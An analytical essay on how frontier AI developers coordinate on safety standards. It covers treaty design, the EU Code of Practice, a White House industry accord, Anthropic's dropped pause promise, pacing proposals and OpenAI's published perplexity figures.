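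Harstad thinks this helps explain why the Paris Agreement, in which countries set their own pledges, has 195 signatories, while only 37 countries ended up with binding emission cuts under Kyoto. Barrett also defends "broad but shallow" treaties. He shows that if we weaken the usual assumption about rationality somewhat, countries will often do better with a treaty that everyone joins. But Harstad finds that a shallow agreement works best when there are many potential members and they differ little. Frontier AI has few developers and they seem to differ a good deal, so his conditions favour a stricter standard with fewer members.

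### Starting weak and tightening later

Supporters of a weak universal standard can reply that the organisers will tighten it once everyone has joined. This is plausible if joining changes what a developer is willing to accept. After E has hired testers to meet level 2, it may find level 3 cheaper than it feared. The organisers will also have learned which tests are worth requiring.

Even so, a standard that starts weak could take a long time to catch up. Suppose E's limit rises by one level a year once it joins, and the standard rises with it until it reaches 6, the limit of the next most reluctant developer. If total safety is the sum of the developers' levels, the five developers score 10 in the first year, then 15, 20 and 25, and 30 every year after that. A standard that starts at level 6 with four developers scores 25 every year. The weak start is 30 points behind in total after three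 years and catches up at the end of the tenth. For a weakest-link safeguard, the weak start is better from the first year.

The calculation assumes that E agrees to each increase. If amendments need unanimous consent, E can keep the standard at level 2 for as long as it likes. Hovi and Sprinz describe how this kind of rule protects whatever the parties have already adopted. It can protect strict measures as well as weak ones. After the UN Security Council imposed economic sanctions on Iraq in 1990, for example, any permanent member could prevent the Council from lifting them.

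A voluntary standard is less protected against weakening because a developer that can't get it loosened can leave. A strict developer's veto therefore does fairly little to prevent looser rules, but a lax developer can still fully block tighter ones. An unchanged standard may also become less useful as models improve, since a test designed for this year's models may miss what next year's can do.

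Adding members can make it harder to reach a consensus on stricter rules. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, a study of the world trade system, investigates whether an organisation that decides by consensus becomes less effective as it grows. A standard could instead start with a small, strict group. *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation* presents a model in which a coalition can become large even if it starts small. The model also has a trade-off between narrow, deep agreements that last and broad, shallow ones that don't.

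Before anyone signs, organisers who still prefer to start with a weak standard should settle how it will be tightened. If the parties to the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer cannot reach a consensus on an amendment, three-quarters of those present and voting can adopt it. If the developers had a similar rule, a majority that raised the level to 6 might drive E out, but E could no longer hold the other four at level 2.

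A more drastic method is to make the existing rules expire and replace them with stricter ones. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) discusses AI chips that enforce rules approved by several parties. If those rules expire without a replacement, the chips revert to a more restrictive baseline. A developer that refused to agree to a replacement would then lose some of its own freedom, which would make refusing less attractive. According to the paper, major states would probably reject a baseline that could keep them from frontier research indefinitely. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) similarly warns that states are less likely to join an agreement if they think its conditions limit their sovereignty. A developer may likewise refuse to sign a weak standard if it expects the rules to tighten automatically.

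A weak standard can also displace a stronger one. Under a universal level 2, the four more willing developers can still practise level 6, which would make the sum 26, slightly better than without E. But if they drop to the agreed level, the sum falls to 10. They have a commercial reason to drop, because a company that meets the agreed standard can tell customers and legislators that it has done what was asked. Legislators may then decide that a law is less urgent.

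It is hard to know how often this happens, because nobody can observe the law that legislators would otherwise have passed. The 2023 White House commitments were meant to last until regulation replaced them, yet three years later the White House obtained another voluntary agreement. The earlier commitments may have reduced the pressure for legislation, but political opposition to regulating AI could explain the delay just as well.

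## The EU Code of Practice and the White House Accord

Two recent standards offer some evidence on whether reluctant developers get weaker terms. The EU's Code of Practice rests on a law that binds developers whether or not they sign, while the White House Accord has no law behind it. Meta refused to sign the Code and, according to several press reports, wrote most of the Accord.

### What the AI Act requires of a refuser

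The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies to any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU. The company must document how it built the model, give information about it to businesses that build products on it, have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of its training data. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers of these models must test them, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against attack. A developer that releases a model under a free and open licence is exempt from some of the documentation duties, unless the model poses systemic risk.

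These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can demand documents, test models itself, order a company to withdraw a model from the market, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with yearly sales of €150 billion, the maximum fine is €4.5 billion. Models that were on the market before August 2025, such as Meta's Llama 4, have until August 2027 to comply.

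The Act describes these duties in general terms, and the Code fills in the detail. The Commission supervises signatories more lightly, mainly checking that they follow the Code, and may count their commitments in their favour when it sets a fine. It also promised to be patient during the first year with signatories that were acting in good faith but had not finished implementing the Code. A company that does not sign must show by other means that it complies with the Act, for example by comparing its own measures with the Code's, and can expect more requests for information.

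These rewards are modest, but refusing doesn't save much either. In the two-developer example, adopting a standard cost 3 units. If the law still requires 2.5 units' worth of that work from a developer that refuses, refusing saves only half a unit, and lighter supervision could easily be worth more than that. This depends on the Commission enforcing the Act, since a developer that expects no enforcement still expects to save the full 3 units.

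### How the Code's drafts changed

Independent experts wrote the Code after consulting almost a thousand participants from companies, universities and campaign groups. Bengio chaired one of the working groups. The experts published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. They published the final text on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks after the legal deadline.

The clearest change was to the list of risks that every signatory has to assess. The first draft named six: cyberattacks, chemical and similar weapons, loss of control, automated AI research, manipulation, and large-scale discrimination. The final text names four and no longer lists automated research or discrimination separately. Signatories still have to look for other systemic risks but have more freedom to decide which ones matter. In March 2025, members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested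 that the third draft made assessing risks to fundamental rights largely voluntary.

The developers had pressed for a softer text. In February 2025 Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, said that Meta would not sign the draft as it stood. Google's Kent Walker called it a step in the wrong direction and objected to its terms on copyright and outside testing. In April the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained that the developers had privileged access to the drafters. The US government was also urging the Commission to drop the Code.

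None of this links a particular company to a particular deletion. The experts also had a legal reason to shorten the list. The Act defines systemic risk as specific to the most capable models, and a much simpler system can discriminate against loan applicants.

The final Code still requires independent evaluators to test a model with systemic risk, unless the model is similarly safe to one that has already passed or the developer cannot find a qualified evaluator. Google announced at the end of July 2025 that it would sign anyway, while repeating some of its concerns. At least one large developer was therefore willing to sign despite its objections, and the drafters did not need to remove the clause to win Google over.

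### Meta's refusal and xAI's partial signature

Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign the Code. Kaplan wrote that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and included measures going "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He also thought it would hold back frontier AI in Europe, and noted that dozens of large European companies had asked for a delay to the Act's duties.

The complaint about scope has some basis. The Act requires developers to test models with systemic risk but does not explicitly require outside testing, which the Code usually does. Still, Meta's behaviour does not look much like bargaining. It refused after the experts had finished, when there was little left to negotiate, and it did not publicly ask for an exemption for itself alone. Meta could be either a sincere objector or a free rider, since the refusal by itself is consistent with both.

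xAI announced on 31 July that it would sign only the chapter on safety and security. It considered other parts of the Code harmful to innovation and the copyright rules excessive. A company trying to avoid the burden of safety work would hardly choose this chapter, since it contains the most demanding duties. But xAI owed most of those duties under the Act in any case, so signing may have been the cheaper way to show compliance. Its failing grade in the Future of Life Institute's index a year later is another reason not to read much into the signature.

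The Commission's August 2025 list of signatories contained about two dozen companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Many of the others were small firms far from the frontier, and no large Chinese developer was on the list.

The Code had no participation threshold, so Meta could not stop it by refusing to sign. The Commission had little reason to offer Meta further concessions for its signature, because the Act would still apply to Meta. This fits the prediction that a developer gets little in return for its consent when the organisers don't need it. The earlier drafts are weaker evidence for this prediction, because nobody knew then how many companies would refuse. The drafters may have softened the Code to avoid the embarrassment of most large developers staying out.

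By December 2026 the Commission had been able to fine developers for only four months, too short a time to tell whether refusing to sign the Code will cost Meta anything.

### Zuckerberg's answer to pacing

In September 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, declined to join Amodei's proposal that developers slow down together. *Zuckerberg's AI dissent is now an antitrust defence* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he cited liability and competition, and that Microsoft did not publicly accept the proposal either. *Musk, Zuckerberg and Huang convinced Trump to block AI regulatory agency*, from the gossip site Celebitchy, quotes a post in which Zuckerberg argued that each lab has the "responsibility and incentive" to move at a safe pace and can do so without the others. In his view, companies already have good reason to make AI agents safe, because people will not use agents that fail to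 do what they ask. He was willing to work with independent evaluators.

If he is right, each developer gains from its own safety work and nobody needs an agreement. That is plausible for faults that customers notice, but much less so for harm to other people, because a model can work well for its paying users while helping one of them attack a hospital.

Zuckerberg had already opposed a stricter arrangement that summer. In July the Google scientist Demis Hassabis proposed an industry-backed body to examine advanced models before release. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokers regulate themselves under government supervision. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had agreed on such a body, according to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, Amodei sotto pressione alla Casa Bianca sui rischi IA*. Administration officials presented the idea to Trump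 and to several developers in mid-August.

Mint's *Mark Zuckerberg voice concern over proposed FINRA-style AI watchdog*, which relays a Politico report, says Zuckerberg told Trump by phone in the week of 17 August that he opposed the plan. Another person briefed on the call said Zuckerberg did not ask Trump to drop the plan but wanted any appointees to share the president's light-touch approach. In an essay that month, Zuckerberg had argued that delaying a model's release by even a month would endanger America's lead over China.

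Elon Musk, who runs xAI, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also lobbied Trump against the body, in separate conversations. All three said it would give too much power to the leading laboratories, and Trump did not go ahead with it. The Wall Street Journal, which Celebitchy quotes, reported that officials had complained to AI executives that it was hard to build a consensus because chief executives who disliked a proposal contacted Trump directly. Access to the president gave these executives something close to a veto, although no rule required their companies' consent.

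### How the Accord came about

The idea for the Accord came up at a state dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, on 24 September, where Zuckerberg sat next to the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson. Gold (2026) first reported the story for Semafor in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*. Zuckerberg then discussed possible principles with Huang and sent a draft to other executives. Five days after the dinner, they agreed to it over lunch at the White House.

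Semafor got the story from one person, and two others confirmed it. Politico then spoke to five people familiar with the meeting, who described Zuckerberg as the accord's chief architect (Stan, 2026, *Zuckerberg drafted Trump’s AI accord, but Microsoft and Amazon didn’t sign*). Two of the five said Huang and administration officials had also helped shape the text. Meta declined to comment. All these sources are anonymous, and some may want to credit or blame Zuckerberg, but their accounts agree on the main points.

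The Accord is about 300 words long. It has four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They should also keep models from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
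3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors oversees all this and receives the reports.

The signatories, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella, Amazon founder Jeff Bezos and Lisa Su of the chip company AMD among the guests who did not sign. Huang had sought support from Nadella and other executives, according to 24h's *Dấu ấn Mark Zuckerberg trong thỏa thuận AI của Nhà Trắng*.

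Microsoft and Amazon are unlikely to have stayed out of the Accord because of its burden, since both had signed the 2023 White House commitments and the EU Code, which were more detailed. Whatever the companies' reasons, the organisers were willing to go ahead without two large developers.

The Accord has no penalties, and it had no timetable when the companies signed it. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the agreement appoints no common auditor and specifies no single method of testing. Two companies could both comply even if one's auditor spent a year inside the company and the other's read a few documents. According to *Read the deal* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and spoke of a committee of about ten people to oversee it.

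### What Anthropic and OpenAI had asked for

The opinion blog AI Central argues that each company signed up to less than it had publicly demanded, which is true of Anthropic and OpenAI.

| What they had publicly supported | Nearest term in the Accord |
|---|---|
| Slowing development when safety requires it (Anthropic) | None |
| Outside evaluators embedded in each company (Anthropic) | An outside auditor for each company |
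| Federal tests of models (Anthropic) | Internal controls, with no common test |
| An industry regulator like FINRA (Anthropic and OpenAI) | Regular meetings about standards |
| Binding federal oversight (Anthropic and OpenAI) | A remark that it "may make sense" to turn the measures into law |

Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had said that each laboratory should set its own pace and that he would accept independent evaluators, and the Accord contains more or less those terms. The theory of proposers predicts that the terms would be close to Meta's position because Meta wrote the first draft, but Meta was also one of the developers least willing to accept anything stricter.

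The disagreement continued after lunch, when a smaller group met in the Roosevelt Room. Infobae's *Los líderes tecnológicos confrontan al CEO de Anthropic por sus advertencias* (2026), which follows a Wall Street Journal report, describes Huang challenging Amodei over his public warnings. Amodei replied that the industry should be open about the risks. According to TecnoAndroid, Zuckerberg responded to Amodei's concerns by saying that the best solution was to get the whole industry to follow the new principles. That day, Amodei told reporters that how to address the risks was "still under discussion", so he evidently did not think the Accord had settled the matter.

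### Deadlines for December and January

On 3 December, officials from the administration's AI task force met the six signatories and set dates for some of the work. CNA (2026) lists the dates from the White House's statement.

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the outside auditor, and announce a process for introducing internal controls |
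| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and "aim to" have the board committee meet to review compliance |

The Accord's deadlines make compliance easier to check. From January, anyone can ask a signatory who its auditor is, and a company without one has missed a deadline. But an auditor hired at the end of December will have at most a month to work before the board committee meets, so the first review will probably cover plans more than results. The companies also seem free to write their own minimum standards, just as they chose their own thresholds after Seoul.

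AI Central also claims that every signatory already operated all four layers. The December deadlines make that doubtful, since companies that already had a team and an auditor would not need time to find them. The Accord may require something new of xAI and Nvidia, which did not take part in METR's pilot assessment.

Governments were also discussing joint safeguards in November. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that American and Chinese officials planned to discuss how to warn each other of safety problems and share methods of testing advanced systems. An emergency channel they had discussed in September was not yet working. An agreement between the two governments would not commit any developer to the Accord, but it could weaken Huang's argument that American rules would let China overtake the United States.

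### Three explanations for the weak text

The first explanation is that a reluctant developer weakened the Accord. Meta opposed the regulator in August, rejected pacing in September and circulated a milder alternative within two weeks. This sequence fits the explanation well, but it differs slightly from the holdout problem in the earlier examples. Zuckerberg wrote a text he could accept and got to the president first, instead of waiting for someone else's draft and demanding an exemption. Anthropic and OpenAI then had to choose between signing his text and being absent from a White House ceremony on AI safety.

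The Accord did not prevent the other companies from also signing a stricter agreement, with or without Meta. If Meta was the only obstacle, it is a little surprising that they did not. However, four consumers had just filed an antitrust suit over the pacing proposal, which may have made joint promises look risky.

A second explanation is that the White House would have accepted nothing stronger. On the day of the signing, Trump said he would "never stifle" the technology. Two weeks earlier he had dismissed fears about AI as a hoax, and Vice President JD Vance had warned that calls for regulation might be a Trojan horse for companies that would profit from regulation. Even before the lobbying succeeded, neither of the models under study in early September would have put the government in charge, according to Constantin (2026) in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run*.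 Biden's White House also obtained a pledge without penalties in 2023, which suggests that presidents of either party get weak terms when they have no law to enforce.

But the administration's view shifted. In June Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models before release. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), sees the Accord as a move in the other direction. Some senior officials had supported the FINRA-style body until Trump abandoned it. He may have done so because three chief executives called him, in which case the developers were partly responsible for the White House's opposition. He may also have disliked the idea already and taken their calls as confirmation.

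The third explanation is that the signatories were content with little. A company risks little by supporting strict rules if it expects the president to reject them. AI Central goes further and sees the Accord as a way for large developers to write future law to suit themselves. If Congress turns the four layers into binding rules, the signatories will already comply, while smaller competitors will have to pay for auditors and oversight teams they lack. The argument is reasonable up to a point, but a law based on 300 vague words would leave most of the important decisions to whoever wrote the details.

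This explanation fits Nvidia and Meta better than OpenAI, which had halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the signing. That was probably a much bigger sacrifice than the Accord will require. Anthropic had its own reasons to be agreeable, since it was preparing to sell shares to the public and had recently been in two disputes with the administration, one of which put it on a Pentagon blacklist, according to TecnoAndroid. A company in that position might sign a weak text even if it wanted a stronger one.

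The White House's attitude probably explains why the Accord has no penalties, since only a government could have imposed them. Meta's role better explains why the Accord contains nothing about pace or a shared evaluator, which the companies could have promised without any new law. Both conclusions are uncertain, because the public evidence consists mostly of anonymous accounts and positions the companies took for an audience.

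### Evidence that would separate them

The most useful evidence would be the drafts that circulated between 24 and 29 September. If Anthropic or OpenAI proposed embedded evaluators and Meta or Nvidia struck them out, the first explanation would be considerably stronger. If officials struck them out, the second would be. If nobody proposed anything stricter, the signatories were either content or had given up in advance, and it would take private messages to tell which. Outsiders can at least see what changed in the EU code because the EU published its drafts, whereas the White House published only the final accord.

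Later events, such as the launch of the standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning without Meta, may also help to decide between these explanations. If the body's rules are much stricter than the Accord, the three companies were not satisfied with weak rules, and either Meta or the White House had been holding them back. If the rules are about as loose, the third explanation, that the companies were satisfied with weak rules, becomes much more plausible. The test is imperfect because fear of antitrust law could also keep the rules loose.

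The midterm elections of November 2026 changed the White House's incentives more than Meta's. Rowe (2026), in *White House cancels tech panel including Zuckerberg and Huang*, reports that the administration called off an event with the two executives after sweeping Democratic victories, in which opposition to AI had played a part. If the administration now asks for stricter terms, the main obstacle to them was probably its own earlier reluctance if all the signatories agree, and Meta if only Meta resists. The December deadlines came a month after the elections, but they added no penalties, and the White House might have set them anyway.

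A clearer sign could come from the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump created on 4 October to coordinate federal policy. Its report on the risks and opportunities of AI is due after 120 days, around the start of February 2027, just after the last deadline. If the report recommends turning the four layers into law, each signatory will have to say whether it still thinks that makes sense.

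## Commitments that depend on what rivals do

The White House Accord contains no promise about the pace of development, and a developer that expects its rivals to continue at full speed has little reason to make one. It might still promise to slow down if its rivals also slow down. Such a conditional commitment holds only while the other developers it names do the same, and it comes in three forms.

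A developer that offers "I will if you will" waits for its rival to act first. One that offers "I will until you stop" begins at once but may quit later if its rival does. One that offers "I will match you" raises or lowers its level of care to follow its rival's.

A developer can change its rival's best choice by promising to adopt only if the rival does. In the two-developer prisoner's dilemma described earlier, if A promises to adopt regardless, B gets 2 by refusing and 1 by adopting, so it refuses. If A will adopt only when B does, B gets 1 by adopting and 0 by refusing, so it adopts. B has to trust A, though, because A would gain 1 unit by breaking its promise once B had adopted.

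Whether "I will until you stop" deters B from stopping depends on how quickly A notices. If the payoffs are yearly and A needs three months to discover that B has stopped, B gets 0.5 units in those three months and nothing afterwards. B would get the same 0.5 from six months of honest adoption, so it gains by stopping only if the arrangement had less than six months left.

Matching has a different weakness. Two developers that copy each other's safeguards stay where they started, so if neither has any, one of them has to adopt some first without requiring the other to do the same.

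### Rival clauses in three company policies

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to manage severe risks from its models. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company "may adjust" its own requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably meaning more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause immediately drew criticism.

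This is a mild form of "I will until you stop". OpenAI starts with its full requirements and may loosen them, within limits, if a rival is careless. But OpenAI itself decides whether another company's safeguards are comparable and whether the extra risk is meaningful.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has a broader condition. In the February 2025 version, the company presented some of its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, reasoning that they do little for society unless every relevant developer applies them. It added that its own adoption of the framework's procedures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. This is closer to "I will if you will", but Google DeepMind did not specify which developers it meant or how many.

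Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contains some measures that depend on what rivals do and some that do not, and GovAI gives an example of each. Anthropic recommends that every developer whose models reach certain capabilities offer a "strong argument" that those models will not make catastrophic harm significantly more likely, but it does not commit to this unconditionally. It does promise to apply at least its ASL-3 protections, a set of stricter safeguards, to models that reach its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, whatever its competitors do.

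Two further promises in the policy refer to rivals directly, according to TIME's report in February 2026. Anthropic promised to match or surpass its competitors' safety efforts, and to delay development if its leaders believed both that it was ahead in the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Under the first promise, rivals can raise the level of safety effort required of Anthropic but can't lower it. The promise to delay depends on how capable rivals are, so it would no longer bind Anthropic once a competitor drew level, however careful that competitor was. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, still has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

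### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless the necessary safeguards were already in place. In *The Voluntary Brake*, theaimonitor says this hard stop made the policy stand out. On 24 February, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced this promise with recurring risk reports and published plans for safety work.

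Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, gave a blunter version of the company's argument that pausing alone could leave the world less safe. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes him telling TIME that the company did not see the sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Supporters of the change add that the hard promise had distorted Anthropic's planning, and that staff could do more useful work towards achievable goals.

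Critics answer that competitors are nearly always pushing ahead, so a promise that gives way to competition will fail when people most need it. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* makes a similar complaint about another Anthropic pledge, to slow down if every rival did the same, calling it "a pledge that never has to be kept" because at least one rival will always refuse.

Anthropic's later conduct doesn't fully support either side. Amodei wrote in October that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up a significant part of its lead. If so, Anthropic could bear a four-month delay on its own, which weakens Kaplan's argument. But the delay began around the time Anthropic dropped the promise and continued for months afterwards, so the critics may have overestimated how much the promise influenced the company's decisions.

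### Five developers who wait for one another

When several developers make conditional promises, small differences between those promises can change the result. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter describes a model in which each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person does. In one example, a hundred people in a square have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins in, and eventually all hundred are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2, nobody would join the person who broke the window.

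Suppose five developers, A to E, will adopt a standard once 0, 1, 2, 4 and 4 others, respectively, have adopted it. A adopts first, then B, then C. D and E each need four others but see only three, so adoption stops.

If all five had adopted, D and E would each see four other adopters and stay. Full adoption is therefore also stable, but barely. If D leaves, E sees only three others and leaves too, which takes the group back to three. Losing an earlier member has an even larger effect, as the table shows for a developer that leaves the full group and never returns.

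| Developer that leaves | Its threshold | Adopters left in the end |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 2 |
| D or E | 4 | 3 |

If A leaves, D and E follow because each now sees only three other adopters. C then sees only B and leaves, and B will not stay alone. Everyone else's participation depends on the developer that adopts without conditions, which is a reason to worry when a company that once made unconditional promises starts to attach conditions.

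Organisers who started with three adopters could also bring in D and E by persuading D alone to lower its threshold from 4 to 3. D would then follow the first three, and E would follow D. Alternatively, D and E could exchange binding promises and adopt on the same day. Each would count the other's promise as an adoption, much as signers of an assurance contract do.

Granovetter warned against inferring people's preferences from what their group does. A crowd that riots can have almost the same preferences as a crowd that breaks only one window. Likewise, an observer who sees three adopters and two holdouts might conclude that D and E oppose the standard, when each would adopt if the other did.

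The model takes each developer's threshold as fixed, but a developer can announce a higher threshold than its real one as a bargaining tactic. The model also assumes that everyone can see who has adopted, which developers often can't. If one developer cheated in secret, the group could still hold together for some time because the others would count it as an adopter.

### The letter, the three steps and who followed

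In July 2026 employees of frontier developers published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking for the means to slow AI development deliberately. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, lists signatories including Amodei and several of his Anthropic co-founders; Anca Dragan, Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment; and Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist. Anthropic endorsed the letter as a company and cited its own research on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors.

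The letter did not commit anyone to slowing down. Staff signatures also seem to be a poor guide to company policy, since Zhao and two other senior Meta researchers signed about two months before Zuckerberg declined to slow down with the others.

Amodei's proposal of 12 September was more specific. It has three steps, and rivals affect each one differently.

| Step | What it involves | Who has to agree |
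|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders with employee-like access check whether a company keeps its safety commitments | Anthropic alone |
| Democratic coordination | Developers in democracies set common standards and limits on the rate of progress | The other developers, with government support |
| Global coordination | Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones | Governments, including China's |

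Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. The evaluators would inspect training as well as finished models. Anthropic committed to this step on its own and asked governments to require the same of other frontier developers. The common limits, in contrast, depend on each company agreeing to them if the others do, and Amodei wants governments to help with this, including through an antitrust exemption. It makes sense to bring in the evaluators first, because they could tell the other companies whether their host was keeping to a limit. A company that broke the limit would then have less time to benefit from it.

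Altman replied that he agreed about pacing and that OpenAI would adopt embedded evaluators too. Musk wrote that "Dario is right", but Outlook India reports that he later said research itself was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Alberto says that Hassabis also expressed support. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan. Only Altman made a specific promise, and it matched the step Anthropic had already taken alone.

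OpenAI might have admitted evaluators even without an unconditional first move by a rival, so its decision doesn't show that such a move works best. Altman said that pacing had been a major topic inside OpenAI for weeks, and Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, had published *An Alien Mind* (2026) six days before Amodei's essay. According to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026), Pachocki's essay called for voluntary slowdowns until developers had common safety standards.

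Amodei offers some evidence that companies copy one another without a formal promise. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. In his second essay, he says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few candidates. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi suspects that some candidates name the practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. Amodei is also Anthropic's chief executive, and his account reflects well on the company.

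Both companies have given evaluators access, though thezvi says neither has granted the full employee-like access it promised, because each has intellectual property to protect. Even so, METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help, after the company agreed to an assessment in October, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

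Anthropic took two more steps without waiting for its rivals. By the time it filed its prospectus on 26 October, it had decided to delay the initial training of its next model. Amodei later said the delay was at least six weeks, from November to January. On 30 November the company said it would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve the capabilities of later ones. It wants the law to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days.

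Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks a 14-day waiting period is hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of models might separate today's from far more dangerous ones. Even if every waiting period delayed the next model by its full length, the total delay would be only 12 weeks. Tech Trenches complains that nobody can confirm the delay because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date. A rival that wanted to match the delay would therefore be unable to verify it.

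Others object to developers setting the pace at all. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed slowing it, and asks whether the industry should police itself. A common limit on progress could help preserve the leader's position, which gives trailing companies a reason to refuse that is unrelated to safety. Anthropic also told investors in its prospectus that the call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines".

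### OpenAI's training figures

On 22 November OpenAI published figures that developers normally treat as trade secrets, and asked other developers to do the same. The figures measure how well its models predict text or code after pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. A model is given a passage and assigns a probability *p* to the token, or fragment of a word, that comes next. Its log-perplexity is the average of −ln *p* over many tokens, so a lower score means better predictions. A score of 0.99 means an average uncertainty equal to that of choosing between about 2.7 equally likely tokens, and a score of 0.76 corresponds to about 2.1.

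OpenAI scored its models on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. A later model that scored about 0.76 began to solve mathematical problems that had been open for years. Pachocki expects further abilities to emerge at scores of 0.68 to 0.70 but does not know what they will be.

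He therefore wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measures, that none will cross until they can understand and monitor their models better. His example of such an improvement, reported in the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, is a successor to the current method of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of bad behaviour. Further limits would follow the first. Altman backed the idea, but PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki proposed no first limit and no date. OpenAI has disclosed its own figures without conditions but left the limits for everyone to negotiate.

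Microsoft followed within a day. Mustafa Suleyman, its head of AI, reported that the company's MAI-2 Base model scored 0.819, close to the score of the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Microsoft had stayed out of the Accord and had not publicly accepted Amodei's proposal, so a developer that avoids one agreement may still join another. But Microsoft's position is unusual because it had access to OpenAI's private test set and uses the same tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, so it could produce a comparable number almost at once.

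In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi urged Anthropic and Google to publish their perplexity figures, which neither had done. Anthropic may have a legal reason for its silence. It had just sold shares to the public, which restricts what it can say until 14 December, and investors might sue over a figure that was missing from its prospectus. Its conduct after that date will be better evidence of whether it intends to reciprocate.

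Even if all the companies published their scores, the scores could be hard to compare. Suppose one company's tokens average 4 bytes of text and another's average 5. If the first company scores 0.8 per token and the second scores 1.0, both score 0.2 per byte, so their models predict equally well even though the second score is 25% higher. Suleyman suggests measuring per byte for this reason. The companies would still need a common test set that nobody had used in training.

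A larger problem is that the score covers only pretraining. GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, although it came out almost three years later and was far more capable. Most of the gains came from later stages of training. A limit on perplexity alone would have allowed all of that progress, so a developer could keep its promise and still pull ahead of its rivals. Pachocki wants other measures alongside perplexity, but until developers agree on them, nobody can say exactly when a rival has crossed the limit.

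### How much one refusal should release

The best argument for making a commitment conditional on what rivals do is that a developer is more likely to keep a promise that doesn't threaten its survival. A company that vows to stop whatever happens will face enormous pressure to reinterpret the vow when stopping would ruin it, and competitors know this. A condition removes the case in which the company would be most tempted to cheat. Like a participation threshold, it can also make free riding less attractive, because a holdout gets no benefit from the others if they adopt only when it does.

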